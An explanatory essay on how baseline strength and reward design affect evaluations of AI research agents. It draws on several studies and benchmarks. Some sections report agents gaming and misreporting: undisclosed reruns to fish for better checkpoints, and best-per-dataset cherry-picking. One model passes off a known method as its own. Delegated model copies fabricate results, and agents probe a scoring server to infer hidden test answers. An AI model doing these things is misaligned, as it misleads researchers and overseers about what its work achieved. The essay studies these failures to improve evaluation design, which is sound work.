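Newer models win such comparisons far more often. *REE* (Xuan, 2026) gave agents up to 12 hours to improve a working solution to each of 100 scientific problems, then compared the result with an established expert solution under comparable conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86% of the problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81%. Agents can get good results without running the baseline themselves.

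Some of the margin in these wins could come from extra tuning, though. The agents' best solutions mostly adapted or combined established methods, and two solutions can face the same test even if only one has had hours of tuning for that particular problem. Such tuning may be useful in practice, but it isn't evidence of a better method.

### Extra runs and selective reporting

An agent can also make an unfair comparison by re-running its own method and keeping the best result, even if it doesn't change the baseline. The clearest example comes from InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours on graphics processors to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. Epoch then compared the models' gains with those of SDPO, a recent technique invented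 by human researchers, whose paper neither model had seen.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs when they made little progress. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing, and only for some of the metrics. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention them in its write-up.

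Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that both models submitted their best result for each dataset. This inflates the average more than choosing a single run and using its scores on all the datasets. Suppose an agent trains an unchanged method five times and tests it on four datasets, and luck shifts each score independently with a standard deviation of 1 point. The average over the four datasets then has a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, so keeping the run with the best average adds an expected 0.58 points, while keeping the best run for each dataset adds 1.16. The method is no better in either case, and a baseline that ran only once gets no such increase.

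Once Owen and Bye excluded the gains from reruns, Fable 5's technique produced no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it also made training much slower. At similar running times, that share fell to 15%. Many human researchers working on fluid equations made the mistake of comparing methods without allowing for their running time.

The models were selective in other ways in their write-ups. They described their new mechanisms in detail, although these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by adapting a partial version of SDPO, but didn't mention SDPO in its submission. The model came out after Epoch had built the test, and it had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. An agent that passes off a known method as its own would also do well under a margin reward,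 as the copied method did in the toy example.

Owen and Bye say they can't tell how far the reruns reflect deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior. Whatever the motive, readers of GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up could not have known that the score was the best of several attempts. The evidence covers only a few models on one research problem.

Some selective presentation is milder. In one paper from the 117-paper audit, Claude Code sometimes highlighted its own method in the results even when it was neither the best nor the second best. A careful reader could notice this from the numbers, but couldn't detect hidden reruns that way.

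### Agents that caught their own mistakes

Before Kirgis and colleagues ran their two case studies, they asked their collaborators what would happen. Seven of the 11 who answered expected the agent to cherry-pick its results or search for a favorable analysis. A review of the logs and code found no significant misrepresentation. Both agents started with more marketable claims and abandoned them when the evidence contradicted them.

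A fair comparison overturned one of these claims, the main one in the second study. The agent was looking for ways to control a language model's personality, and a reviewing model rejected its draft and asked for stronger experiments. The agent later ran the fair comparison by training a rival method with the same budget as its own. An agent optimizing only for a large margin would have had no reason to run that test.

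The other agent found an error in a surprising result that had seemed to reverse its main finding. The agents also delegated work to other copies of the model, which invented or misreported results five times. The agent in charge caught all five cases before they reached the final paper, but it had instructions to double-check this work, so this doesn't show that agents will do so unprompted.

The agents' papers were honest but not good. The human researchers who had written the original papers gave the agents' versions 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, objecting to badly chosen data, unsupported conclusions and unclear writing. These reviewers knew that an AI had written the versions they graded, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Several leading members of the team also disclose, as a possible bias, that they doubt runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. These possible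 biases matter more for the grades than for the five errors in the logs.

Lee and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol reported its method's failures but stopped trying to improve it. The method beat the baseline when it used 80% of the data for fitting, but lost when it used all of the data. It also did worse on all three materials used to test whether it worked elsewhere. This is disappointing as research, but far better than reporting only the 80% result.

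### Would human papers pass the same audits?

None of these studies applied the same test to human papers, so we can't say whether agents make more unfair comparisons than people do. Zhang and colleagues did score 200 human submissions to ICLR, half of them accepted, but only with the tool that reads manuscripts. That tool barely separated the accepted papers (5.59 on average) from the rejected ones (5.34), whereas the conference's reviewers had given them averages of 6.54 and 5.02.

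Auditors often couldn't check a human paper against its files. For example, none of the released code in Shehzad and Jannach's sample of recommender papers included the baselines. Agents usually leave a much fuller record, so auditors can find faults that would stay hidden in a human paper.

Papers written by humans also contain inconsistent numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a study that used the program statcheck to recalculate about 250,000 published statistics in psychology and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. The field is different and the test is narrower, since statcheck only compares numbers within a paper, but the result shows that it is unrealistic to expect an agent's papers to be free of errors.

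### Did a reward cause this behavior?

The audits show what agents did but not why. None of them showed that developers had rewarded these models in training for their margin over a baseline, and most of the training behind commercial models is secret. An agent could have learned to make weak comparisons from human papers, where they are common. It could also be responding to its instructions, or be bad at planning experiments.

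All three agents in the 117-paper audit had the same topics and the same brief guidelines, yet the share of each agent's papers that didn't match their files ranged from 5% to 77%. The task alone can't explain that range. Differences in the models or the software around them must also matter, but training rewards are only one possible cause.

The reruns in InnovationEval look more like reward hacking, because the models knew they were inflating the score. But the models could have picked up this habit from training on quite different tasks. OpenAI acknowledges cases of cheating and of "fabricating research results" in its documentation for GPT-5.6, R&D World reports. A model with a general tendency to cheat might rerun a useless method even if nobody had rewarded it for beating a baseline.

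When Kirgis and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol repeat the study on tabular data and write a paper, it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. In InnovationEval, where it had to beat a baseline's score, it re-ran its method and did not disclose this. We would expect this difference if a numerical target encourages unfair comparisons, even without further training. But the paper-writing task was run only once, and the two tasks also differed in subject, software and budget, so the target may not explain the difference.

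## If the baseline is fixed in advance, does its strength still matter?

A designer can stop the agent from weakening the baseline by freezing it, that is, fixing its code or score before the agent starts. Whether a frozen baseline's strength still matters depends on the form of the reward. If the reward is the margin on a single task, raising the baseline from 70 to 76 lowers every reward by 6 and doesn't change what the agent learns. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, the same increase greatly changes what the agent learns, because a score of 73, for example, no longer earns a reward.

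### Four rewards from the same score

Let the agent's score be *s*, the frozen baseline's score *b*, and the best attainable score *o*. The designer could reward the raw score *s*, the margin *s* − *b*, a pass/fail result (1 if *s* is above *b*, otherwise 0), or the fraction of the possible improvement over the baseline that the agent achieves, (*s* − *b*)/(*o* − *b*). The table applies all four rewards to the toy example, where *o* = 100.

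| Reward | Old method, untuned | New method, untuned | Old method, tuned | New method, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 70 | 71 | 76 | 77 |
| Margin over 70 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Margin over 76 | −6 | −5 | 0 | 1 |
| Pass mark at 70 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pass mark at 76 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Headroom closed from 70 | 0 | 0.20/6 ≈ 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Headroom closed from 76 | −0.25 | −0.21 | 0 | 0.04 |

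If the pass mark is 70, an agent earns the full reward by tuning the old method and gets nothing extra for finding the new one. If the pass mark is 76, the agent earns a reward only by finding the new method and tuning it.

### Why a constant drops out

Subtracting a fixed score doesn't change what training favours (see the first section). If one policy averages 77 and another 73, the gap between them is 4 points whatever the baseline is. Dividing by the headroom, a fixed positive number, doesn't change the ranking either. It only changes the size of the training steps, which are 25% larger with a baseline of 76 than with one of 70 (1/24 against 1/30), much as if the designer had raised the learning rate.

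The usual version of GRPO removes even that difference, because after subtracting the group's mean reward it also divides by the group's spread (the standard deviation). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the division makes updates comparable between prompts with different ranges of reward. If a designer multiplies every reward *r* by a positive number *a* and adds *c*, then

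(*ar* + *c* − (*a* × mean + *c*)) / (*a* × spread) = (*r* − mean) / spread

and both *a* and *c* disappear. If the four attempts in the table form one group, the raw scores, the margins and the headroom fractions all become −1.15, −0.82, +0.82 and +1.15, with either baseline.

*SetGRPO* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked this on saved responses by shifting the rewards and multiplying them by up to three. The resulting updates pointed in almost exactly the same direction as before, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction.

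The argument holds only if the designer subtracts the baseline from every attempt, including failures. Suppose a crashed run gets a reward of 0. If the reward is the raw score, crashing is by far the worst outcome. If the reward is the margin over a baseline of 76, crashing ties with the tuned old method and beats the untuned new method, which gets −5. The agent could then learn to submit nothing when it expects to fall short of the baseline. A lower baseline would make this less of a problem, and giving crashes a reward of −76 would solve it.

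### Where the strength of the baseline comes back

GRPO cancels shifts and rescalings of the reward, but it doesn't cancel a pass mark. With the mark at 70, the tuned old and new methods both get a normalised reward of +0.58, so training encourages tuning the old method. With a stronger baseline that puts the mark at 76, the tuned old method gets −0.58 and the tuned new method gets +1.73, so training discourages tuning the old method.

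A strong baseline has the drawback of making the reward rare. If one attempt in 50 passes and GRPO compares eight attempts at a time, no attempt passes in 85% of the groups. All eight rewards are then equal, so the agent learns nothing from them. A very weak baseline eventually has the same effect. Once 95% of attempts pass, all eight pass in about two-thirds of the groups, and the agent has little left to learn even if much better methods exist.

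Designers might add a small bonus for the score itself, so that the agent still learns from failed attempts. But GRPO can greatly amplify that bonus. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) shows that when every attempt in a group fails, dividing by the spread of rewards can make tiny differences count as much as large ones. In the toy example, a bonus of 0.001 per point would hardly matter in a group with a pass, but if every attempt failed, it would push the agent towards tuning the old method about as hard as a reward based on the raw score would.

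Clipping replaces rewards outside a chosen range with the nearest permitted value, and it also makes the baseline matter. If a designer replaces negative margins with zero, the rewards over a baseline of 70 stay at 0, 1, 6 and 7, but those over 76 become 0, 0, 0 and 1. Chi and colleagues instead clip at the score of an uninformative model, so moving the baseline wouldn't change where clipping starts. One agent's submission to their benchmark scored 38.3 on a task where guessing scores 50, so it was clipped to 0, the same result as a submission with no working model.

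A nonlinear transformation of graded rewards has a similar but milder effect. As *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out, group normalisation removes only shifts and rescalings, so the nonlinearity remains. With a pass mark, there are only two possible rewards, so changing their values amounts to a shift and rescaling. GRPO's updates therefore depend on which attempts count as wins, not on whether a win is worth 1 or 10.

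The scale of the reward matters again when an agent trains on several tasks. *CorrGRPO* (2026) notes that multiplying one group's objective by a positive number doesn't change the direction of that group's update, but using different multipliers for different groups can change the direction of the combined update. If a designer rewards the fraction of headroom closed and doesn't divide by the spread, a point gained over a baseline of 95 counts six times as much as a point gained over a baseline of 70, because the headroom is 5 points instead of 30.

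Dividing by the spread removes this weighting but creates another. *Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on trajectory planning, shows that GRPO in effect weights each group by 1 over its spread, so a point of score counts for more in groups whose attempts score alike. The cancellation also fails if the designer adds several benchmark scores into one reward, since GRPO normalises only the total. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that rescaling the individual rewards can then change which attempts GRPO favours.

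Even when the reward is the raw score, the baseline matters if a designer uses it to choose which attempts to keep for training, as in Cai and colleagues' filter. The tuned old method would pass a frozen baseline of 70 but not one of 76.

### Three formulas in use

**Performance gap recovered.** Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced this measure to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They used a weak model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. They trained a strong model on the weak model's answers, trained another copy of the strong model on the correct answers, and calculated

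(student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

where the ceiling is the score of the copy that learned from correct answers. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Getting started with AI alignment research*, gives accuracies of 0.65 for the teacher, 0.655 for the student and 0.699 for the ceiling. The student therefore recovered 0.005/0.049, or about 10%, of the gap.

The ceiling is a trained model, so it can be weak for the same reasons as a baseline. If poor tuning had lowered its score to 0.68, the same student would have recovered 17%. A small gap between teacher and ceiling also makes the measure very sensitive to small changes in score. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), one teacher scored 0.579 on the MMLU test and the ceiling was 0.609, so each percentage point was a third of the gap. On another test, the teacher scored 0.894 and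 the ceiling was only 0.891. The formula is meaningless in that case, because a student that beat both with 0.900 would get −2.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues scored research agents with this formula in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They also tuned several older methods by hand, the best of which recovered 0.23 of the gap. Those methods don't affect the agents' scores, because zero on the scale is the weak teacher's performance. Tuning them better could make an agent's result look less impressive, but its score would stay the same.

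**The closed fraction and its geometric mean.** Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents train small models to stop behaving badly, for example by flattering users or making unsupported claims. For each benchmark they calculated

(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and the optimum is 1. One benchmark for unsupported claims had a baseline of 0.577, so a method that reached 0.7 would close 0.123/0.423, or 29%, of the headroom.

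They then combined the results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* fractions, and set the score to zero if any benchmark was at or below its baseline. In one experiment, agents worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. The agents' best method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark, but the corresponding figures on two related benchmarks were −11.9% and 2.0%. The plain average is 20.3%, but the geometric-mean score is zero because one result was below its baseline.

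With this formula, the strength of a frozen baseline can change which method wins. Suppose method A scores 0.60 on each of two benchmarks, while method B scores 0.52 on the first and 0.75 on the second. If both baselines are 0.50, A gets 20% and B gets 14%. If both are 0.30, A gets 43% and B gets 45%, because the lower baseline makes B's poor result on the first benchmark look like a substantial gain.

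Chen and colleagues replaced the formula when they scored ten kinds of bad behavior together, because many had little room to improve and a single one left at its baseline would have reduced the score to zero. The new score is the share of the ten that improved, multiplied by the geometric mean of the fraction of headroom closed on those that improved. The best method that passed their other checks closed between 9.4% and 53.7% of the headroom on each of the ten, for a score of 21.6%.

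With this replacement, an agent that maximizes the score can do better by leaving a problem alone than by improving it slightly. The 9.4% was for harmful uplift, or giving dangerous help. If the method had made no progress there and the other nine results had stayed the same, it would still have scored 21.4%. If it had closed 1% of the headroom, its score would have dropped to 17.3%, because that small fraction would have entered the geometric mean. A separate check rejects methods that make any of the ten results significantly worse, but it doesn't remove this incentive.

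**The two-part scale in AI4AI-Bench.** As the first section described, the baseline gets 0.1 on this scale and a perfect score gets 1.0. Above the baseline, the formula is

0.1 + 0.9 × (φ(*s*) − φ(*b*)) / (φ(*o*) − φ(*b*))

where φ is a transformation that Chi and colleagues choose for each metric. For most metrics φ leaves the score alone or reverses its sign, but for perplexity it is the negative logarithm. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

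One of the tasks is to remove most of a language model's weights while keeping it accurate. The baseline's perplexity is 53.4, and a perfect score is 1. A submission that lowers perplexity to 16.2 covers 37.2 of the 52.4 points between the baseline and a perfect score, or 71%. On the logarithmic scale, the same submission goes from 3.98 to 2.79, which is only 30% of the way to 0. The reward is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.37, whereas without the logarithmic transformation it would have been 0.74.

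Chi and colleagues use the logarithm because it turns perplexity into the average prediction error, which their other likelihood-based task also measures. With the logarithm, halving the perplexity also earns the same reward from any starting point above the baseline. Without it, an agent would earn most of the available reward for fixing a very poor model and little for later improvements.

The reward also rises faster above the baseline than below it, so the baseline's strength affects how much risk the agent should take. Suppose one policy always scores 76 out of 100, while another scores 70 half the time and 80 the other half, for an average of 75. With a baseline of 70, the steady policy earns an average reward of 0.28 and the risky one 0.25. With a baseline of 76, the steady policy earns 0.10 and the risky one 0.17. A designer may want the stronger baseline to favor risk in this way,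 since one excellent method is often worth more than many mediocre ones.

### What freezing the baseline can't do

A frozen baseline removes the margin reward's incentive to make the old method worse, but the agent can still earn a reward by tuning the old method and presenting it as a new idea. In the toy example, a margin reward gives 6 points for tuning and 1 for the new idea, whether the baseline is 70 or 76. The stronger baseline gives readers a less inflated margin but doesn't change the agent's incentives. To change them, the designer needs a pass mark or a bend in the reward near the tuned score, or some way to recognise tuning.

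Chi and colleagues tried to recognise it by having a language model read each submission's code. Of the 263 submissions with a change it could classify, 141 altered only how the training run went, such as its length, its hyperparameters or which saved copy of the model to keep. Their scores averaged 0.126, slightly above the 0.1 for matching the baseline. The 122 that changed how the model learned averaged 0.226, but stronger agents made more of these, so the kind of change may not explain the whole difference. The rules allowed this tuning, and agents could do it without misrepresenting their work. But an agent trained on these scores would have some reason to tune, even if its developers wanted new algorithms.

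An agent can also beat a frozen score through luck. If the pass mark is the tuned old method's median score over many runs, a fresh run of the same method will beat it half the time, and the best of five runs will beat it 97% of the time. Wen, Qiu and colleagues saw agents try many random seeds, keep the best model and use it to train the next one. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and 26 of these involved re-running the same method in the hope of a higher score. A designer can reduce the problem by taking only the agent's code and training from scratch for the final score, as Chi and colleagues do, and by averaging several such runs.

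## How strong are the fixed baselines in current research environments?

Four teams have published enough detail about their research environments to show where the baselines came from. One team used starter code that people had already improved a great deal, and another used released training code unchanged. A third spent a week tuning older methods by hand, and the fourth used models that had received no extra training. Changing settings accounts for the agents' entire gain in one task and only a small part of it in another. For most of the other tasks, nobody has run the experiment that would show how much of the gain comes from changing settings.

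### Starter code from a course and a contest

Both baselines in Si and colleagues' study were starting points that people had competed to improve. Students in a Stanford graduate course on language models worked on the mathematics task as an assignment, under the same limit on training time. The pretraining task comes from a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

On the mathematics task, the agents' best solution beat the GRPO baseline by 21.4 points but the best student by only 0.6 points (69.4% to 68.8%). The 0.6-point lead could be luck, because the score was the highest validation accuracy at any point during training, there was no separate test set, and the winning solution was the best of 500 ideas from one model.

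That model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, switched from GRPO to a simpler policy-gradient method and then tuned it. The simpler method was already an option in the starter code, so switching only required changing one setting. In the published examples, Sonnet also raised the learning rate from the default of 0.00001 to as much as 0.00003.

Si and colleagues had a language model sort all the ideas into those that only changed existing settings and those that needed new code. Higher scores are better for mathematics, but lower scores are better for pretraining, where the score is the validation error after 25 minutes.

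| Task and baseline | Model | Share of ideas that only changed settings | Best of these | Best idea with new code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 48.0% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 69.4% | 67.4% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4% | 50.4% | 61.6% |
| | GPT-5 | 5% | 50.2% | 60.0% |
| Pretraining, 3.255 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31% | 3.208 | 3.208 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 9% | 3.147 | 3.141 |
| | GPT-5 | 15% | 3.195 | 3.170 |

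On the mathematics task, a change of settings produced the whole 21.4-point gain. Opus and GPT-5 each tried only about 20 changes of settings, compared with about 200 for Sonnet, and mostly wrote new algorithms. Their best algorithms beat the baseline by 12 to 14 points, but the simpler method, properly tuned, scored another 8 or 9 points higher.

New code doesn't seem to have added much to the tuned settings either. In three published examples, Sonnet kept the simpler method and the higher learning rate and added a bonus for longer reasoning, a store of past successes to learn from again, or a reward for varied answers. These scored 65.6%, 39.4% and 19.2%, all worse than the best settings alone, though they are only examples.

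The pretraining results are less clear-cut. Ideas labeled as changing only settings achieved all of Sonnet's best improvement, 95% of Opus's and 71% of GPT-5's. But the labels are rough, because many ideas combined changes to settings with other changes. Opus's best idea widened parts of the network and added connections between layers, and also changed the learning rate, the weight decay and several other settings.

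This baseline was also much slower than what people had achieved. The agents cut its time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but that was still about nine times as long as the human record of 2.1 minutes in December 2025.

The improvements missing from the baseline may have affected what the model learned during reinforcement learning. As the first section described, the average reward rose while the best reward did not, and by the end 119 of 128 ideas were one of two simple changes, either normalizing the network's internal values differently or averaging the model's weights over training. Weight averaging also appears in the best pretraining solution from each of the three models in the search. If the baseline had already included it, proposing it would have been no better than submitting the baseline unchanged.

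A stronger baseline might not have prevented the collapse, though, because the model could have settled on another change that reliably ran. Much of what the model learned was probably how to avoid crashes. Failed runs earned zero, and after training the average idea still scored below the baseline on both tasks. On mathematics, the average rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, compared with the baseline's 48.0%.

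### The code that ships with a repository

Chi and colleagues use a repository's published training code as the baseline. An agent has four hours to work and can run a quick practice test as often as it likes. The team then trains from scratch with the agent's code for up to 12 hours, scores the last three saved models with a program the agent has never seen, and counts the best score. They train and score the repository's original code the same way.

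Chi and colleagues argue that this is the strictest comparison available, because the two sides differ only in their code.

But the same time limit doesn't guarantee the same amount of training. In one task, a language model learns by reinforcement to solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The repository's code stops after about 46 minutes (2,746 seconds), which is 6% of the 12-hour limit. The instructions require agents' code to make meaningful use of the whole period, so an agent can gain an advantage over this baseline just by following them. Across the benchmark, 253 of the 263 submissions with a classifiable change altered how long training ran or how often it saved the model.

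Re-running old code also doesn't retune it, and settings that suited the original work may not be the best ones for these tasks. For example, the preference-training task scores models on how strictly they follow instructions, and the code-writing task uses a reduced dataset of 8,005 examples.

Of the 290 attempts, 124 scored below the baseline, including 19 that produced no usable model. Results differ enormously between tasks, so this total doesn't by itself show that the baselines are strong. The table includes only attempts that produced a working model and excludes ties.

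| Task | Baseline | Attempts that beat it | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging image classifiers | 68.6% | 28 of 28 | 70.1% |
| Pruning a language model (perplexity, lower is better) | 53.4 | 27 of 28 | 13.0 |
| Learning mathematics from a stronger model | 43.6% | 5 of 25 | 44.9% |
| Fine-tuning on code | 12.7% | 2 of 28 | 13.8% |

In the first task, the provided baseline averages the weights of 72 image classifiers. One agent compared this with some alternatives on 2,000 practice images. The plain average scored 68.80%, the best single classifier scored 69.35%, and an average built by adding only classifiers that helped scored 70.25%. The single classifier's score is slightly inflated because it was chosen as the best of 72 on the same images, but the baseline may be no better than one of the classifiers it averages. A designer could have found this out in an afternoon.

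The pruning baseline removes 70% of a model's weights and does not retrain the rest. Agents could train the remaining weights, and one that did so reduced the perplexity to about 13. This result is useful, but it compares a model that was trained after pruning with one that was not.

It is harder to say why agents rarely won the last two tasks. The baselines could be well tuned, or four hours could be too short to find an improvement. Each baseline is also a single score without an error bar, so some of the seven wins could be noise.

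Across the benchmark, the 122 submissions that changed the learning procedure scored 0.100 higher on average than the 141 that didn't, as the last section described. Without the Sokoban task, the gap narrows to 0.054. Even the smaller gap doesn't measure what new algorithms contribute, because submissions that changed the algorithm usually changed settings too. To separate the effects, someone would have to run the original algorithm with each submission's training length and hyperparameters.

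On Sokoban, the new algorithms probably account for most of the improvement. The shipped code solved 17% of the puzzles, and five attempts solved all of them. Instead of using reinforcement learning, the successful agents trained the model to copy the moves of a program that finds the best solution. Longer training alone seems unlikely to have taken the original method from 17% to 100%.

### Older methods tuned by hand

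Of the four teams, Wen, Qiu and colleagues put the most work into their baselines. Their agents had to train a strong model using only a weak model's judgments about which of two chat answers was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best method recovered 0.23 of the performance gap. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 0.97 of the gap in five days, for about $18,000.

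Two specialists spent a week on tuning, which is more than most baselines get, but the agents still had more time. They worked for 800 hours in total, whereas two people working eight hours a day for a week would work 112 hours. The agents also started with the researchers' code for the older methods, and could combine or replace those methods.

Some of the agents' methods used extra computation that could also have improved the older methods. One that reached 0.93 trains 16 models from different random seeds and combines their predictions. Combining models helps most methods, so a fair test of the new idea would also combine 16 models for the baseline.

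The agents could also send predictions to a server as often as they wanted and get back the share of the gap they had recovered, though they never saw the correct answers. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set essentially a validation set. Besides picking lucky seeds, some agents worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. Only a very strict limit on submissions, around ten in hundreds of hours, prevented this. With looser limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully.

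Tests on other data suggest that much of the gain is real. The researchers applied their two selected methods to mathematics and coding problems, retuning only the hyperparameters. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding result worse. Lucky seeds on the chat data couldn't produce a 0.94 on mathematics, but the coding results show that the margin over the baseline can shrink a lot on a new task.

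The margin nearly disappeared at a larger scale. Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' better methods, which had scored 0.78 on the original task, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that they set it up poorly, because they tried only one simple way of reading the model's preferences. One trial of one method, with a possibly poor setup, is little evidence about the agents' other ideas, but it does show that beating a carefully tuned baseline on small models doesn't guarantee a useful method for large ones.

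Anthropic also says it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, with one objective measure of success. The study doesn't separate tuning from new ideas, so the share of the 0.74 margin that comes from tuning is unknown.

### A model with no extra training

Chen and colleagues had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 fix ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models. For each behavior, the baseline was the same model before the agents trained it. This baseline needs no tuning, so a designer can't under-tune it, but almost any helpful training will beat it.

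For each problem, the team also rejected any model that scored above 0.9 or below 0.05 on any of the safety benchmarks, then chose the remaining model with the most room to improve. This makes sense in a study about fixing faults, since a model without the fault would be no use, but it means the gains are weaker evidence about models that behave fairly well to begin with.

Choosing a model because it scored low can slightly exaggerate the gain. Suppose five models are equally safe and answer about half the questions correctly on each of four benchmarks with 200 questions. By chance, the lowest of the five averages would be about 2 points too low. If the same measurement then served as the baseline, about 2 points of the agents' measured gain would be due to chance. This is small compared with their results, which closed between 26% and 96% of the headroom.

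More seriously, ordinary fine-tuning might have done just as well. Chen and colleagues tested something close to this for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated beliefs. They repeated the search with restrictions on the training method, and each run tried at least 150 methods.

| What the agents could use | Most headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on data they created | 4.5% |
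| Supervised fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, plus training the model to match output probabilities from a version of itself | 18.7% |
| Any method | 26.4% |

If supervised fine-tuning had been the baseline, the agents would still have kept most of their margin. Even after 150 attempts, the plainest approach reached less than a quarter of the unrestricted result. This is good evidence that the choice of training method mattered more than the tuning, but it covers only one kind of behavior and one model, with a single run for each restriction.

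The study also has a human baseline. Researchers with AI safety experience had up to eight hours to write a proposal, which the team then implemented and ran with three random seeds. Twenty-eight people wrote 30 proposals, covering seven of the ten problems. Chen and colleagues report the best human and agent results for each problem, including these three.

| Problem | Human proposals | Best valid human result | Methods the agents tried | Best agent result |
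|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 6 | 51% | 163 | 82% |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 12% | 221 | 26% |
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 10% | 152 | 67% |

The human researchers never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents received a score after every attempt. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. On the four problems where a valid human idea scored above zero, five agents working in parallel took 8.6 hours on average, or about 43 agent-hours, to beat the best of a few human ideas.

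Chen and colleagues also warn that the agents' figure is too high because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Suppose all 150 methods are equally good and raise a model from 50% to 80% on four benchmarks with 200 questions each. By a rough calculation, the luckiest would appear to close 7 or 8 more points of headroom than it really does. That couldn't explain the 57-point gap on jailbreaks, but it could account for half of the 14-point gap on sycophancy.

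Separate audits for two of the problems suggest that the top-ranked methods improve on those in the middle by less than their scores imply. Another model invented new situations to provoke the bad behavior and rated the worst response from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. For deception, the original model got 7.5, a method near the middle of the agents' ranking got 5.4 and the winner got 5.7. For obeying instructions hidden in text, the corresponding ratings were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The methods near the middle achieved most of the benefit, but Chen and colleagues say that four methods for each problem are too few to tell whether the benefit really levels off.

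The safety scores also don't measure instruction following, which the original models did better. All ten winning methods lowered the score on a test of it, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The team's check for lost abilities only caught drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, so every winner passed.

### Published scores, official releases and human experts

Other designers take their reference score from outside the environment. AIRS-Bench uses the best published result as the top of its scale. This takes no extra work and sets a much higher standard than starter code usually does, but the published score may come from a different test setup. The dispute over reinforcement learning for mathematics showed that such differences can change a score by 15 points.

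PostTrainBench gives agents a base model to train and compares the result with the developer's own instruction-trained release. Chi and colleagues point out that an agent's best options there are to collect better data or start from a better model, so it may win without a better algorithm. An advantage of this baseline is that the developer has usually put a great deal of work into it. Chen and colleagues used the same kind of baseline when they had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The agent closed 65% of the gap between the early version and a perfect safety score, which was a large improvement but less than the 72% closed by the released Opus 4.8.

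Human experts can also provide a reference, as in the REE benchmark and InnovationEval, but its strength depends on the conditions they work under. The students in the Stanford course could test and improve their ideas, and the best of them came within a point of the agents, while the safety researchers could neither test nor improve theirs. A "human baseline" may therefore be the winning entry in a long contest or an untested first draft.

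### What to check before freezing a baseline

Designers could find most of these weaknesses before any agent starts work. The first step is to run an ordinary hyperparameter search on the baseline, including any alternative methods its code already offers. This search would have covered the simpler method that won in Si and colleagues' mathematics task. Designers can plot the expected best score against the number of trials, as Dodge and colleagues recommend, and stop searching when the curve flattens.

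Standard search software can be enough to beat a fixed baseline. Chi and colleagues cite a study of Karpathy's research loop in which the agent's edits behaved much like a hyperparameter search and did worse than two standard search programs.

Repeated baseline runs would take a manageable amount of compute compared with testing the agents. For the eight AI4AI-Bench tasks that involve training, 20 full-length runs of each baseline would take at most 1,920 hours on one processor, while scoring 29 submissions on each task takes up to 2,784 hours. These baseline runs should use the whole time allowance, unlike the Sokoban code that stopped after 46 minutes.

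The final version of the baseline needs several runs with different seeds. The Sokoban baseline solved 87 of 512 puzzles (17%), but chance in which puzzles were drawn gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14% to 20%, and training adds more variation. Chi and colleagues warn their agents not to treat one training run as a full measure of the noise, and the same applies to the baseline. If the reward depends on beating the baseline's score, the threshold should be far enough above the baseline's average that a lucky rerun of the baseline would rarely reach it.

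Designers can also test a baseline by letting a weak agent try the task first. Even at its lowest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lowest-scoring system in AI4AI-Bench, beat the shipped method for averaging classifiers. When even weak agents nearly always win, the baseline probably lacks an easy improvement that the designer should add. A good second test is to let a stronger agent change only the settings, which shows how much reward is available without a new idea.

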